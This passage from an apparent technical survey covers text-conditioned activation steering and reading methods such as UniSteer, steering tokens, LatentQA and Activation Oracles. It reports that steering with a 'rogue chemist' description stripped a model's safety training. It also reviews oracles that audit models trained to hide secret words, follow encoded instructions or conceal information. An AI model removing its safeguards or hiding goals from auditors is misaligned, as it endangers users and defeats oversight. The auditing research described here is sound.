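Shi and colleagues tested joint conditions on *RECAST* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which extracts its constraints from existing responses. A program can check some constraints, such as length, keywords or a required opening, but others, such as tone, need a judge model. The test set repeats the same tasks with 5, 10, 15 or all available constraints, and each level includes the constraints of the level below.

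The UniSteer paper uses the versions with up to 5 and up to 10 constraints. An answer succeeds only if it meets every constraint that a program can check. The table shows the percentage of answers that succeed.

| Model and number of constraints | No edit | Difference of means | RepE | LoReFT | ODESteer | UniSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, up to 5 | 12.85 | 13.65 | 14.46 | 12.65 | 9.61 | **14.66** |
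| Llama 1B, up to 10 | 5.62 | 5.82 | 5.82 | 5.22 | 3.61 | **6.83** |
| Qwen 1.5B, up to 5 | 11.04 | 11.24 | 12.85 | 10.44 | **13.66** | 12.85 |
| Qwen 1.5B, up to 10 | 5.02 | 5.22 | 4.82 | 4.81 | 5.04 | **6.63** |
| Qwen 7B, up to 5 | **21.49** | 20.68 | 21.29 | 20.06 | 15.06 | **21.49** |
| Qwen 7B, up to 10 | 10.44 | 10.04 | 11.45 | 8.84 | 9.04 | **13.05** |

UniSteer is best or tied for best in five of the six rows, but the improvements are small. On Qwen2.5-7B, it made no difference with five constraints and raised the success rate from 10.44% to 13.05% with ten. The percentages fit a test set of 498 prompts, so this is an increase from 52 successes to 65. That increase would be convincing if the edit had fixed 13 answers and broken none, but could easily be chance if it had fixed 40 and broken 27. Shi and colleagues do not report these counts. They also tried six guidance scales for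 each model and number of constraints, which makes a chance improvement more likely.

The prompts already state the constraints, so UniSteer's text condition repeats them. The unedited model therefore serves as a prompting baseline, which UniSteer's tests on single behaviours lack. The results measure what the edit adds to the written instructions. They do not show whether a joint condition could impose ten constraints by itself. Testing that would require stating the constraints only in the condition.

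In one example, the task was to write a promotional email for a bakery, using "artisan breads" once and "handmade bread" once. The unedited Qwen 1.5B used the first phrase more than once and left out the second, while the edited model met both constraints. This would be hard for the steering baselines because they have one direction for each type of constraint, and a direction averaged over many required phrases can't specify a particular one. Stolfo and colleagues suspect the same problem explains why their vector for ending with a given sentence worked poorly.

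Shi and colleagues found that the best guidance scale varied with the model and the number of constraints. On Qwen2.5-7B with five constraints, no scale they tried gave a consistent improvement. They suggest that editing disturbs a model unnecessarily when it already follows the constraints, but this model fails on 78.5% of the prompts, so it had plenty of room to improve. The edit may help with some constraints and harm others. Success rates for individual constraints would show whether this happens, but the paper reports only the all-or-nothing score. That score also ignores tone and style, so an edit could raise it while making the answer's tone or style worse.

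### The "start with" test

If UniSteer handles a joint condition correctly, it should apply each requirement to the relevant part of the answer. A required opening, for example, should mainly affect the beginning. To test this, Shi and colleagues computed a difference-of-means direction for "start with" constraints. They subtracted each token's original activation from its edited one and measured the cosine similarity between this change and the "start with" direction. The similarity was clearly higher at the start of the response than in the middle or at the end.

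This shows that the edit varies with position, but not that the words in the condition cause the variation. The steering network also receives the token's position as an input, so it could have learned to push early tokens in a certain direction regardless of the condition. Running the same test without the "start with" requirement would show whether that requirement causes the variation, but the paper does not report this test.

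Cosine similarity also does not measure the size of the change. As the AxBench results showed, a direction that detects something well may barely affect the text. Checking whether the required opening appears more often would be a more direct test.

A "start with" constraint is also the easiest to place, since every response begins at a known position. For an "end with" constraint, the network would need to detect that the answer is about to finish, which it can't determine from a token's position. The paper has no such test for "end with" or any other type of constraint.

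### A trained "and"

In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) treat combining requirements as a skill that can be learned separately. They add tokens to the end of the prompt without changing the model's weights or internal activations. Each token is a trained input vector that stands for one behaviour, such as answering in Spanish. Training makes the model's next-token probabilities with the token match its probabilities with the written instruction, which appears in ten phrasings.

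They then freeze these tokens and train another for "and". The model receives the user's prompt followed by, for example, the tokens for "Spanish", "and" and "10–50 words", and is trained to match how it behaves when given both instructions in writing. A penalty keeps the "and" token at right angles to the behaviour tokens, so that it does not turn into another behaviour.

The study covers 15 behaviours that a program can check: five languages, four length ranges, three capitalisation styles and three limits on the number of sentences. Four of these behaviours, including German and title case, were not used to train the "and" token. The following table gives the percentage of Qwen3-8B's answers that met every requirement, averaged over all orders.

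| Method | Two, all familiar | Two, with a held-out behaviour | Three, all familiar | Three, with a held-out behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | 90.7 | 71.8 | 83.7 | 54.0 |
| Behaviour tokens side by side | 81.3 | 62.1 | 59.6 | 33.2 |
| Behaviour tokens with the ordinary word "and" | 82.9 | 66.4 | 68.8 | 47.1 |
| Behaviour tokens with the trained "and" | 90.9 | **76.9** | 83.1 | 59.5 |
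| Trained "and" plus written instructions | **92.2** | 76.3 | **87.9** | **62.9** |
| Merged LoRA adapters | 81.5 | 44.8 | 58.4 | 17.6 |
| Added steering vectors | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

With three requirements and a held-out behaviour, the trained "and" raises success from 33.2% to 59.5%, while the ordinary word "and" gives only about half of that gain. The trained "and" also works with behaviours that were absent from its training, so it must have learned something fairly general about combining tokens.

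The tokens' advantage over written instructions is less reliable. On Qwen3-8B, they did about five points better on combinations with a held-out behaviour but no better on familiar ones. On Llama3-8B and Gemma3-4B, they did slightly worse than written instructions on combinations with a held-out behaviour. Using tokens and instructions together beat instructions alone on all seven models in that comparison, by 0.3 to 12.7 points.

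The four held-out behaviours were held out only from the training of the "and" token. Each still has its own token, trained on 50,000 prompts. A user cannot type a new description and get a token for it, as they could with HyperSteer, FLAS or UniSteer. But a shared steering model could in principle have a trained component for combining descriptions.

Added vectors almost always failed in this study, which contrasts with the results of Kang and colleagues and with the score of 49.6 that Gurgurov and colleagues measured for constant vectors. A judge rated the quality of the few successful answers at 1.1 out of 5, and Radevski and colleagues describe the outputs as broken, so the vectors were probably too strong or in the wrong layers. The task was also harder, because a constant push towards short answers can't easily produce an answer of 70 to 90 words. The result is weak evidence against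 adding vectors in general.

### Conflicts, negation and order

None of these studies tests requirements that plainly contradict each other. Guo and colleagues excluded contradictory constraints. Stolfo and colleagues expect conflicting instructions to cause trouble but did not try any. The nearest case is in a footnote, where Radevski and colleagues note that title case conflicts with German capitalization rules.

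Milder conflicts are common. Somebody may want a concise answer that still includes every safety warning. With added vectors, the only way to give the warnings priority is to make their vector stronger. A joint condition could state the priority in words ("Be concise, but never leave out a safety warning"), though UniSteer would probably need training examples with such priorities before the wording made any difference.

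Some evidence suggests that a vector made from a negated instruction can have the opposite of its intended effect. Stolfo and colleagues made vectors from instructions to avoid a given word and found that the forbidden word was among the tokens these vectors favoured, so adding the vector made the word more likely to appear. The instruction has to mention the word, and the difference in activations evidently captured the mention more than the "not". They solved the problem by subtracting a vector for including the word, which reduced the word's frequency both with and without a written instruction.

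The same remedy works for velocity changes: a system can subtract the change for an unwanted condition. A joint condition such as "Be brief but not rude" has no separate part to subtract, so it depends on the encoder to represent the negation, which frozen text encoders do unreliably. RECAST includes constraints that forbid certain keywords or commas, but Shi and colleagues do not report results by constraint type, so it is unknown how well UniSteer follows these constraints.

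The order of the requirements doesn't matter when a method adds vectors at one layer or adds velocity changes, because sums do not depend on order. It can matter when a method reads the requirements as a sequence. Radevski and colleagues compared the best and worst orders for each combination of three behaviours. On Qwen3-8B, the average gap was 18.1 percentage points for written instructions, 25.5 for tokens with the trained "and", and 15.2 for both together. UniSteer's encoder also reads its condition in order, but the paper reports no test of different orders.

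### More requirements and new combinations

Models follow written instructions less reliably as the number of constraints grows. In tests by Guo and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B met all the program-checked constraints in 21.5% of answers when the prompt had 5 constraints, 12.5% when it had 10 and 3.5% when it had 15. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model of 2025, did so in 25.5%, 21% and 16.5% of answers.

UniSteer's results cover at most ten constraints. On all three models, its gains relative to the unedited model were larger with ten constraints than with five. On Llama, for example, they were 22% with ten and 14% with five. This trend is only tentatively encouraging, because it rests on between 6 and 13 extra successes per model and the training data also covered up to ten constraints.

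Steering tokens did worse than written instructions when they had to combine four requirements instead of three. Radevski and colleagues added a token for JSON output to Qwen3-14B. With three behaviours, the tokens succeeded in 76.3% of cases and instructions in 70.6%. With four, the tokens fell to 53.5%, below the 64.4% for instructions, and the gap between their best and worst orders grew to 60 points. Using tokens and instructions together worked best, at 67.5%. Training the "and" token on triples as well as pairs did not help this model with three behaviours, and its success rate on combinations with a held-out behaviour fell from 68.0% to 63.9%.

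With three requirements, jointly trained gates scored at least 80 on every model, the strongest result for activation edits. But each combination needs its own training, and twenty attributes form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. For a pair without joint training, a user would have to use separately trained gates, which scored lower than written instructions. Gurgurov and colleagues report that the gates transfer to six languages left out of training, though a new language is a smaller change than a new pair of behaviours.

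A joint condition should have the advantage here, since a new combination only has to be written down. RECAST partly tests this. Its constraints include specific phrases and numbers, so few test conditions can have appeared word for word in training, but training and testing use the same types of constraint. Shi and colleagues give "Be concise and harmless" as an example of a joint condition but report no test that combines two traits, or a trait with a formatting rule. The closest evidence from another method is the language-and-conciseness test by Kang and colleagues, where written instructions generally worked better than adding the vectors.

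## Reading activations with text descriptions

People can also use text to find out what an activation contains. A linear probe must be retrained for each new set of labels, but a method that takes text needs only a new description or question. Shi and colleagues use UniSteer's flow model to choose between candidate descriptions of an activation. LatentQA and Activation Oracles use a language model to answer open-ended questions about activations.

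### UniSteer's classifier

Suppose someone wants to know whether an activation comes from toxic text. They write two descriptions, one for toxic content and one for non-toxic content. Under the first description, Shi and colleagues follow the learned velocity field from the activation a back towards noise, stopping at a turning point τ. They then follow the field forward again under the same description, which gives a reconstruction ã. The score, which they call the reconstruction energy, is the squared distance between the two:

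E(c) = ‖a − ã(c)‖²

They do the same with the second description and choose the description with the lower energy. The only difference from steering is that the description stays the same at the turning point.

Shi and colleagues tested the classifier on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements for evaluating detectors of subtle hate speech. The table shows accuracy, with AUC in brackets. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a toxic text above a non-toxic one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

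| Target model | UniSteer | LoReFT | Difference of means | RepE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | **0.80** (0.88) | **0.80** (**0.89**) | 0.65 (0.65) | 0.46 (0.50) |
| Qwen 1.5B | **0.82** (**0.90**) | 0.77 (0.87) | 0.67 (0.73) | 0.76 (0.85) |
| Qwen 7B | **0.85** (**0.92**) | 0.77 (0.86) | 0.72 (0.77) | 0.52 (0.46) |

UniSteer is the most accurate method on both Qwen models and ties with LoReFT on Llama. None of the methods trained on ToxiGen. The baselines learned from harmfulness labels in UniSteer's training corpus, so all four had to transfer what they learned to a new kind of text.

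However, the baselines are weak. RepE does worse than guessing on Qwen 7B, and LoReFT was designed to edit activations rather than read them. Linear probes detected concepts very well on AxBench and are the obvious baseline, but Shi and colleagues did not include one. They also did not ask the target model whether the text is toxic.

### What the reconstruction error measures

The classifier is based on the idea that the right description should reconstruct the activation best. However, its energy consists entirely of numerical error. An exact solution would retrace the same path and return to a under every description, as in an edit with two identical conditions, so every energy would be zero.

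A simple case shows what this error depends on. Let the activation be a single number and the velocity be v = ka, where k depends on the description. Shi and colleagues use Euler's method, as FLAS does. One step of length h backwards gives

a − hka = (1 − hk)a

The velocity at this new point is k(1 − hk)a, so one step forwards gives

ã = (1 − hk)a + hk(1 − hk)a = (1 − h²k²)a

The difference from the starting point is h²k²a, and the energy is its square:

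E = h⁴k⁴a²

With a = 2, h = 0.5 and k = 1, the activation goes back to 1 and forward to 1.5, so the energy is 0.25. If another description has k = 0.5, the activation goes back to 1.5 and forward to 1.875, so the energy is about 0.016. The classifier would choose the second description because its velocity changes less along the path. The calculation does not depend on whether the activation is typical of that description. Taking ten smaller steps over the same interval would reduce the first energy from 0.25 to about 0.002.

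How, then, can the classifier reach 85% accuracy? The likely answer is that a well-trained flow is more constrained than this example. UniSteer learns to predict a − a₀, where a₀ is the noise mixed into the activation. At time 1 the mixture contains no noise, so it gives no information about a₀, which is zero on average. The best prediction is therefore a itself, whatever the description. A single backward step of length h = 1 − τ always leads to τa, and the energy after the forward step is

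E(c) = h²‖a − v(τa, τ, c)‖²

Apart from the factor h², this is UniSteer's training error when the noise vector is zero. A description that fits the activation should usually give a smaller training error, so the numerical error can help indicate how well a description fits.

In the Gaussian example used earlier for UniSteer's edits, activations have a mean of 1 under one description and 4 under the other, both with a standard deviation of 1. For an activation of 1.5 and τ = 0.5, the backward step leads to 0.75. The velocity there is 1 under the first description and 4 under the second, so the reconstructions are 1.25 and 2.75. The energies are about 0.06 and 1.56, and the classifier correctly chooses the description with the nearer mean. More steps would shrink both energies but keep their order.

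The score can rank two descriptions in the wrong order when the activations for one vary more than those for the other. Suppose the activations for one description have a standard deviation of 3 and a mean 5 away from the activation being scored, while those for the other have a standard deviation of 1 and a mean 1 away. With one step and τ = 0.5, both energies are 0.25, although the activation is about seven times as probable under the second description. The score favours descriptions with more varied activations, and activations for "non-toxic" presumably vary more than those for "toxic".

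This analysis uses the published formula and assumes an ideal flow, so it cannot show how large the errors are in practice. The errors depend on the turning point and the number of steps, which Shi and colleagues list for their four generation benchmarks but not for ToxiGen. It would be useful to test whether accuracy stays as high with more steps.

Shi and colleagues take the idea from diffusion classifiers for images, but these use a different score. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, add known noise ε to an image x and have the network predict that noise under each candidate prompt. The prompt with the lowest average error wins:

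average of ‖ε − ε_predicted(x_t, t, c)‖²

Here x_t is the noisy image. More precise arithmetic would not remove this error, because the network cannot know exactly which noise was added. The error also approximates a bound on the probability of the image under the prompt, which gives it a theoretical justification. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*, also from 2023, describes a similar method that uses templates to turn class labels into prompts, much as UniSteer does with its labels.

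The errors vary greatly with the noise, so Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues use the same noise samples for every prompt and compare the differences in error between prompts. Classifying one pet photograph by breed, with about 37 breeds to choose from, still takes many runs of the network and about 18 seconds on one graphics processor. The same method would work for UniSteer without further training. UniSteer would mix the activation with many noise vectors and average the error in predicting a − a₀ given each description. Comparing this method with the round trip would show whether the round trip has any advantage besides speed.

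### LatentQA

A classifier can only choose among the descriptions it receives. With LatentQA, which first appeared in 2024, a user can ask an open question such as "What is the assistant's persona?" Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) fine-tune a copy of the target model, which they call the decoder, to answer such questions from activations.

To create the training data, Pan and colleagues had OpenAI's o1-preview write instructions (for example, to speak like a pirate), along with conversations and questions about them. The target model processes an instruction and a user's message, and the software records its activations at layer 15. It inserts these at the bottom layer of the decoder, followed by a question such as "How will the assistant speak?" Training makes the decoder more likely to answer "Like a pirate". Some examples leave out the activations of the instruction itself, so the decoder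 cannot copy its words and has to rely on information that attention has carried into later tokens. The dataset has 16,732 items, covering goals, personas and facts stated in the prompt.

In one test, a hidden system prompt told Llama-3-8B to pretend to be a famous person. The decoder received only the activations of the user's messages, and GPT-4 used the decoder's answers to pick a name from a list of 25. It picked correctly for all 25 people on an easy list and for 92% on a harder list of scientists. When GPT-4 read the whole visible conversation instead, its accuracy was 2.7 percentage points lower on the easy list and 18.7 points lower on the harder one. With a smaller decoder of one billion parameters, accuracy was only 30% on the easy list and 12% on the harder one.

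In another test, each method had to identify facts about a subject, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. The decoder was right 70% of the time, averaged over six kinds of fact, compared with 38% for linear probes and 32% for Patchscopes, a similar method that involves no training.

### Writing to a model through the decoder

The decoder can also change a model's behaviour. Pan and colleagues express the desired behaviour as a question and answer, such as "Is the model biased?" and "No". They then calculate what change to the activations would make the decoder more likely to give this answer. Repeated small changes in that direction would steer the activations towards the described behaviour.

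In their experiments, however, Pan and colleagues use these changes to update the target model's weights, so the method as tested is a form of fine-tuning rather than activation steering as defined here. It also needs a separate round of optimisation for each new description, while HyperSteer, FLAS and UniSteer can use a new description without further optimisation.

They tested the decoder on CrowS-Pairs, which contains pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they express a stereotype. With the description "Be an unbiased person", the share of pairs for which Llama-3-8B assigned a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence fell from 64.3% to 60.9%. Adding "Pretend you are unbiased" to the prompt instead raised the share to 67.9%. DPO, trained on labelled examples of bias, reached 61.7%, which is within the margin of error of the decoder's result. The decoder needed no such examples,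 but its effect was small.

The effect was much larger with descriptions such as "Be a rogue chemist interested in developing chemical weapons". The changed models gave harmful answers to all 30 harmful requests in the test and to 87% of the 30 harmless ones, while the unchanged model gave none. So a decoder trained to read activations can also remove a model's safety training.

### Answers from reconstructed text

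A correct answer does not show that the decoder has read anything beyond the input text. If the activations contain enough information to reconstruct "the capital of France", a decoder that is a language model can work out France's currency from its own knowledge. Researchers call this problem text inversion.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, repeated the test of factual questions with Llama 3.1 8B. The LatentQA decoder averaged 0.64, as did an ordinary copy of Llama given the text instead of the activations. Li and colleagues then trained another model to reconstruct the text from the activations and passed its output to an ordinary Llama, which also averaged 0.64. So a decoder can score this high without learning anything about the target model's own knowledge.

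The hidden-persona test is less vulnerable to this problem, since GPT-4 did worse when given the visible conversation. But the persona was written in the target model's prompt, so recovering it could also be a kind of text reconstruction.

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues invented people with fictional countries, foods and sports, and fine-tuned the target model on their biographies. They then used prompts containing the names but none of the facts. The target model had learned the facts, yet the decoder answered none of the questions correctly.

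After the decoder was also trained on facts about invented people, it scored between 0.15 and 0.33, depending on the type of fact. It evidently recognised the names and answered from its own training instead of reading the facts from the target model. In a further test, only the decoder was trained on the facts, so the target model contained nothing about them to read, and the decoder still scored between 0.12 and 0.45.

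### Activation Oracles

LatentQA's training data covers only a few types of question, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists generalisation among its technical challenges. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tried to improve generalisation with more varied data. Their training set of about a million examples combines LatentQA's questions with yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets. It also includes a task that needs no labels, in which the model predicts the words before or after a piece of text from that text's activations.

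An Activation Oracle is a copy of the target model with a LoRA adapter. Its prompt contains placeholder tokens and a question. After the oracle's second layer, the software adds the target model's activation v to the activation h at each placeholder, rescaled to the same length:

h' = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

If h = (3, 4), its length is 5, so an activation v = (0, 20) contributes (0, 5), and the sum is (3, 9). An activation v = (0, 2) gives the same sum, because the formula keeps only the direction of v. This lets the same oracle read activations from different layers, but it discards any information in their length.

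Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the oracles could identify information that a model used but did not state in its text. In the Taboo test, each of 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internal states. In another test, a version of Llama 70B followed encoded instructions without revealing them. The oracle identified the instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of that kind.

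They also tested whether an oracle could identify what fine-tuning had changed. They gave it the difference between a model's activations before and after training on, for example, risky financial advice. An auditing agent then used the oracle's description to guess what the training was about. The guesses scored an average of 2 out of 5, enough to identify the subject, and did as well as those from an existing method that needs tuning for each task.

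These results are harder to explain by text inversion, at least for Taboo, because the text never contains the word. Karvonen and colleagues also built a version of the test with invented people. Oracles for the open models answered correctly about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% without oracle training, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The oracles had never been trained on these facts, so they must have read some of the target models' knowledge, though they missed most of it.

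### The same words with different states behind them

Text inversion is easiest to detect when the text stays the same and only the model's state changes. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) gave Qwen3-32B problems that were either complete or missing a necessary fact. They collected 54 phrases from its reasoning that could occur in either case, such as "That means we only need to". They gave an activation oracle the activations from these phrases and asked it whether information was missing. It gave the same classification in 53 of the 54 cases and never identified the missing fact.

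This is strong evidence that the oracle is insensitive to the model's state only if the model had detected that something was missing. Otherwise, the activations may have contained no information about the omission for the oracle to read.

They also edited the reasoning before a point where the model changed its mind, so that the model had a different reason for the change but the tokens the oracle read stayed the same. In the few cases where the oracle correctly updated its answer, it repeated a keyword that appeared just before those tokens.

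The oracle's own knowledge also caused problems. Jakkli and colleagues used oracles to find out what Qwen was concealing about politically sensitive events in China. An oracle given no activations sometimes revealed more than one given them. The oracle is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen, so it already knows about these events, and the fine-tuning seems to have made it less likely to withhold what it knows.

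Many answers were also too vague to check. A judge model classed 49.4% of 77 answers about the model's reasoning as vague or generic. But the oracle detected a weak steering vector for talking like a pirate before the text visibly changed, so it can sometimes pick up information that a reader of the output would miss.

### Concepts that an oracle fails to report

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that training an oracle on a particular model's activations made the oracle worse at reading that model. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to each hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and then trained an oracle on each version's activations.

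For models that were trained only on the word game and gave hints, an oracle trained on the original Qwen named the secret word in 94% of cases. The figure was 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for those trained on a model with the same secret. When one model had both "leaf" and "moon" as secrets, the oracle trained on a model with the secret "leaf" was much more likely to report "moon", and vice versa. All the oracles were less accurate on models that had learned to refuse requests for the word, and the differences between oracles were smaller.

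This is probably because the secret leaves a similar trace in every training example. That trace does not help the oracle answer any particular question, so the oracle learns to ignore it.

The information does not seem to disappear, since linear probes could still identify the word from the oracle's own activations far more often than chance. These probes may partly be recognising the fine-tuned model rather than the word. But removing the oracle's fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23 also made it more likely to name the secret, which suggests that the information was there and the fine-tuning kept it out of the answer. Training an oracle on a suspect model could therefore make the oracle worst at reporting what that model is hiding.

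### Confidence

An auditor could handle wrong answers more easily if the oracle gave a reliable confidence score with each answer. Confidence scores are well calibrated if, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compares five ways to get a confidence score, using four oracles and the secret-word test.

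They first asked each oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. The oracle for Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" almost every time. They also had the oracles answer each question twenty times and measured how often the most common answer appeared. If the auditor knows the possible answers, the oracle can instead calculate the probability of each one and choose the most likely. The last three columns of the table give the probability that a correct answer receives a higher confidence than a wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

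| Target model | Accuracy, free answer | Accuracy, choice of 20 words | Written confidence | Agreement between answers | Probability from 20-word list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4% | 64.6% | 0.516 | 0.829 | 0.940 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.4% | 53.3% | 0.404 | 0.851 | 0.936 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.7% | 59.0% | 0.500 | 0.724 | 0.922 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43.3% | 55.0% | 0.531 | 0.887 | 0.959 |

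The numbers the oracles write are useless, but the other two methods work fairly well. Giving the oracles a list of 20 words to choose from also makes them much more accurate. Most of their wrong answers without the list are generic words such as "secret" or "password", and the list stops these from competing with the correct word for probability.

An oracle therefore often has more information than its free answer shows, and a set of candidate descriptions like UniSteer's helps to reveal it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) similarly asks an oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment, reverses the order of the options to cancel any preference for the last one, and compares the scores of the two words. However, someone looking for an unknown goal cannot put it on the list of candidates.

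### Better training and its measured effect

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) changed the training to reduce vague and invented answers. Their largest improvement came from training on new questions written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which split the target model's reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the first part's text but plausibly answerable from its activations. They also trained on text that the target model had written, used activations from five neighbouring layers, and doubled the strength with which they added the activations to the oracle.

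The oracle's score on AObench, Bauer and colleagues' own set of tests, rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where guessing would score 0. The new questions alone raised it to 0.310. A combined measure of how well the oracle avoids invented details rose from 68.8% to 84.6%, and a score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205. Bauer and colleagues call the gains in ability marginal and the gains in ease of use substantial.

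Their tests also suggest that the original oracles were better than they seemed. Oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" to every yes-or-no question. On one test of sycophancy, the original oracle was right only 50% of the time, but its relative probabilities for "Yes" and "No" gave an AUC of 0.83. This bias cannot fully explain the poor results of Jakkli and colleagues, who had already used the AUC in their own sycophancy test and got 0.60.

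Researchers can also reduce invented answers without new training. On the secret-word test, an oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues kept only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed, accuracy rose to 94.3%, but they discarded about four fifths of the cases.

These changes leave open how much the oracles depend on text. In an early experiment, a model trained on the same task with the preceding text instead of the activations performed about as well, although Bauer and colleagues are too unsure of this result to treat it as strong evidence. The oracles they trained for specific tasks consistently matched linear probes but never clearly beat them. A probe is still the simpler choice when the label is known and there are enough examples.

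## When the words do not pick out the intended feature

Text conditions are easiest to trust, for editing or for reading, if the words correspond to something particular inside the model, but they may not. An edit made with "Be helpful." could produce helpful answers by changing a different internal feature, such as one that controls length, or the model may have no single feature for helpfulness. The identification problem is that we cannot tell from the answers alone which case holds.

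### Different edits with the same output

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, state the problem mathematically. For a small edit with steering vector v and strength α, the model's output scores change by approximately

αJv

where J is a table of how strongly each output score responds to each number in the activation. If some other vector v₀ has no effect on the output, so that Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ produce the same output.

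Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and the only output score rises by 1 when either number rises by 1. The edits (2, 0) and (0, 2) both raise the score by 2, although they are at right angles. The edit (3, −1) also raises it by 2, although its cosine similarity with (0, 2) is −0.32. If one number represented usefulness and the other length, nobody could tell from the score which one an edit had changed.

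The argument is less general than it looks. J varies with the prompt, so a vector with no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another. A model also has far more output scores than activation numbers, so there may be no direction that J maps exactly to zero. Venkatesh and Kurapath rely on earlier work suggesting that some directions have almost no effect on a large network's output.

They also ran experiments on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with five traits, including politeness and agreeableness. Adding random unit vectors at right angles to a difference-of-means vector hardly changed the trait scores. This is weak evidence, since a random direction among thousands probably has little to do with the trait. They then compared the difference of means with the direction along which the activations varied most. The two vectors had cosine similarities between −0.54 and 0.32, yet the trait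 scores they produced never differed by more than about a quarter of a standard deviation. Two vectors that both had little effect would also produce similar scores, so the comparison is convincing only where each vector clearly changes the trait.

### Helpful, long and agreeable

Confounded training data makes the problem worse. Suppose that 80% of the responses labelled "Be helpful." are long, compared with 30% of the others, and that 70% agree with the user, compared with 40% of the others. To keep the arithmetic simple, let an activation have three numbers, which are 1 or 0 depending on whether the response is useful, long and agreeable. The two means are (1, 0.8, 0.7) and (0, 0.3, 0.4), so the steering vector is

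v = (1, 0.5, 0.3)

Anyone who steers with v makes the answers longer and more agreeable as well as more useful.

A trained steering network could learn the same mixture. Training would reward HyperSteer and FLAS for making tokens that prolong the answer or praise the user's idea more likely, and most of UniSteer's training activations would come from long, agreeable responses. Collecting more responses of the same kind would not help, because the averages would stay the same.

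Separating the three attributes requires responses in which they come apart:

| Response | Useful | Long | Agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefly corrects the user's mistake and solves the problem | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Endorses the user's plan and explains in detail how to carry it out | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Argues with the user at length and misses the problem | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Briefly praises the user and solves nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 |

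With equal numbers of each, the means are (1, 0.5, 0.5) for useful responses and (0, 0.5, 0.5) for the others. The difference is (1, 0, 0), as it should be.

These four types are enough for a difference of means, but a more flexible network could still learn the wrong feature. In the table, a response is useful exactly when it is either both long and agreeable or neither, and a network could learn this pattern instead of usefulness. Only a dataset with all eight combinations of usefulness, length and agreeableness would rule that out. Ten yes-or-no attributes have 1,024 combinations, so in practice researchers have to guess which confounds matter most. Joint conditions such as "Be helpful and brief" should also help, because they give the network other words to associate with length.

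Researchers who use steering to study how texts affect readers face a similar difficulty. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) steered models with SAE features to produce texts that differ mainly in one respect. They warn that steering is rarely "surgical" and is likely to change correlated features too. Controlling for the rest of the text with its full embedding doesn't solve this, because a good embedding also reveals whether the text has the target feature, which leaves no comparable texts with and without it. They therefore remove the part of the embedding that the target feature's measured strength predicts, and control for the remainder. This improved their estimates in simulations. But it cannot replace data like the table above, because if length always varies with the feature, removing the feature from the controls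 removes length too.

### From an SAE feature to an AxBench score

The systems trained on AxBench are several steps removed from the features that gave the benchmark its concepts:

1. An SAE learns a feature that is active on certain texts.
2. A language model reads some of these texts and writes a label.
3. GPT-4o-mini writes responses that fit the label.
4. HyperSteer or FLAS learns to make these responses more likely, with the label as the text condition.
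5. GPT-4o-mini rates the steered answers against the same label.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026), which presents SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models, describes how features usually get their labels. An automatic pipeline collects the passages where a feature is most active, and a stronger model summarises what they have in common. Alternatively, a researcher can start from a concept, collect texts with and without it, and look for the features whose average activity differs most between the two sets.

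Once a feature has a label, the later training and scoring steps do not depend on the feature itself. Suppose that a feature responds to the letters "coff" and receives the label "references to coffee". GPT-4o-mini writes responses about espresso and cafés, and the steering network learns to produce similar ones. The judge gives these a high score because they discuss coffee, even though the feature also responds to the word "coffin". A good AxBench score therefore shows that a system can produce output that fits a description, but it is no evidence that the edit recovered the feature behind the label.

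Two results suggest that recovering the original feature is unnecessary and may not help. In the comparison by Sun and colleagues, steering with the original SAE features scored 0.151 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.191 on Gemma-2-9B, less than a quarter of HyperSteer's scores on labels held out from its training. If HyperSteer worked by finding the original features, steering with them directly should have worked about as well. FLAS also works well on Qwen3-4B with concepts from Gemma. Qwen may have similar features, but the SAEs that supplied the labels were not trained on it.

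### A coffee feature that responds to coffins

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined SAEs for all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, with feature labels from OpenAI's o4-mini. Some labels were accurate. A feature labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. When the researchers strengthened it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

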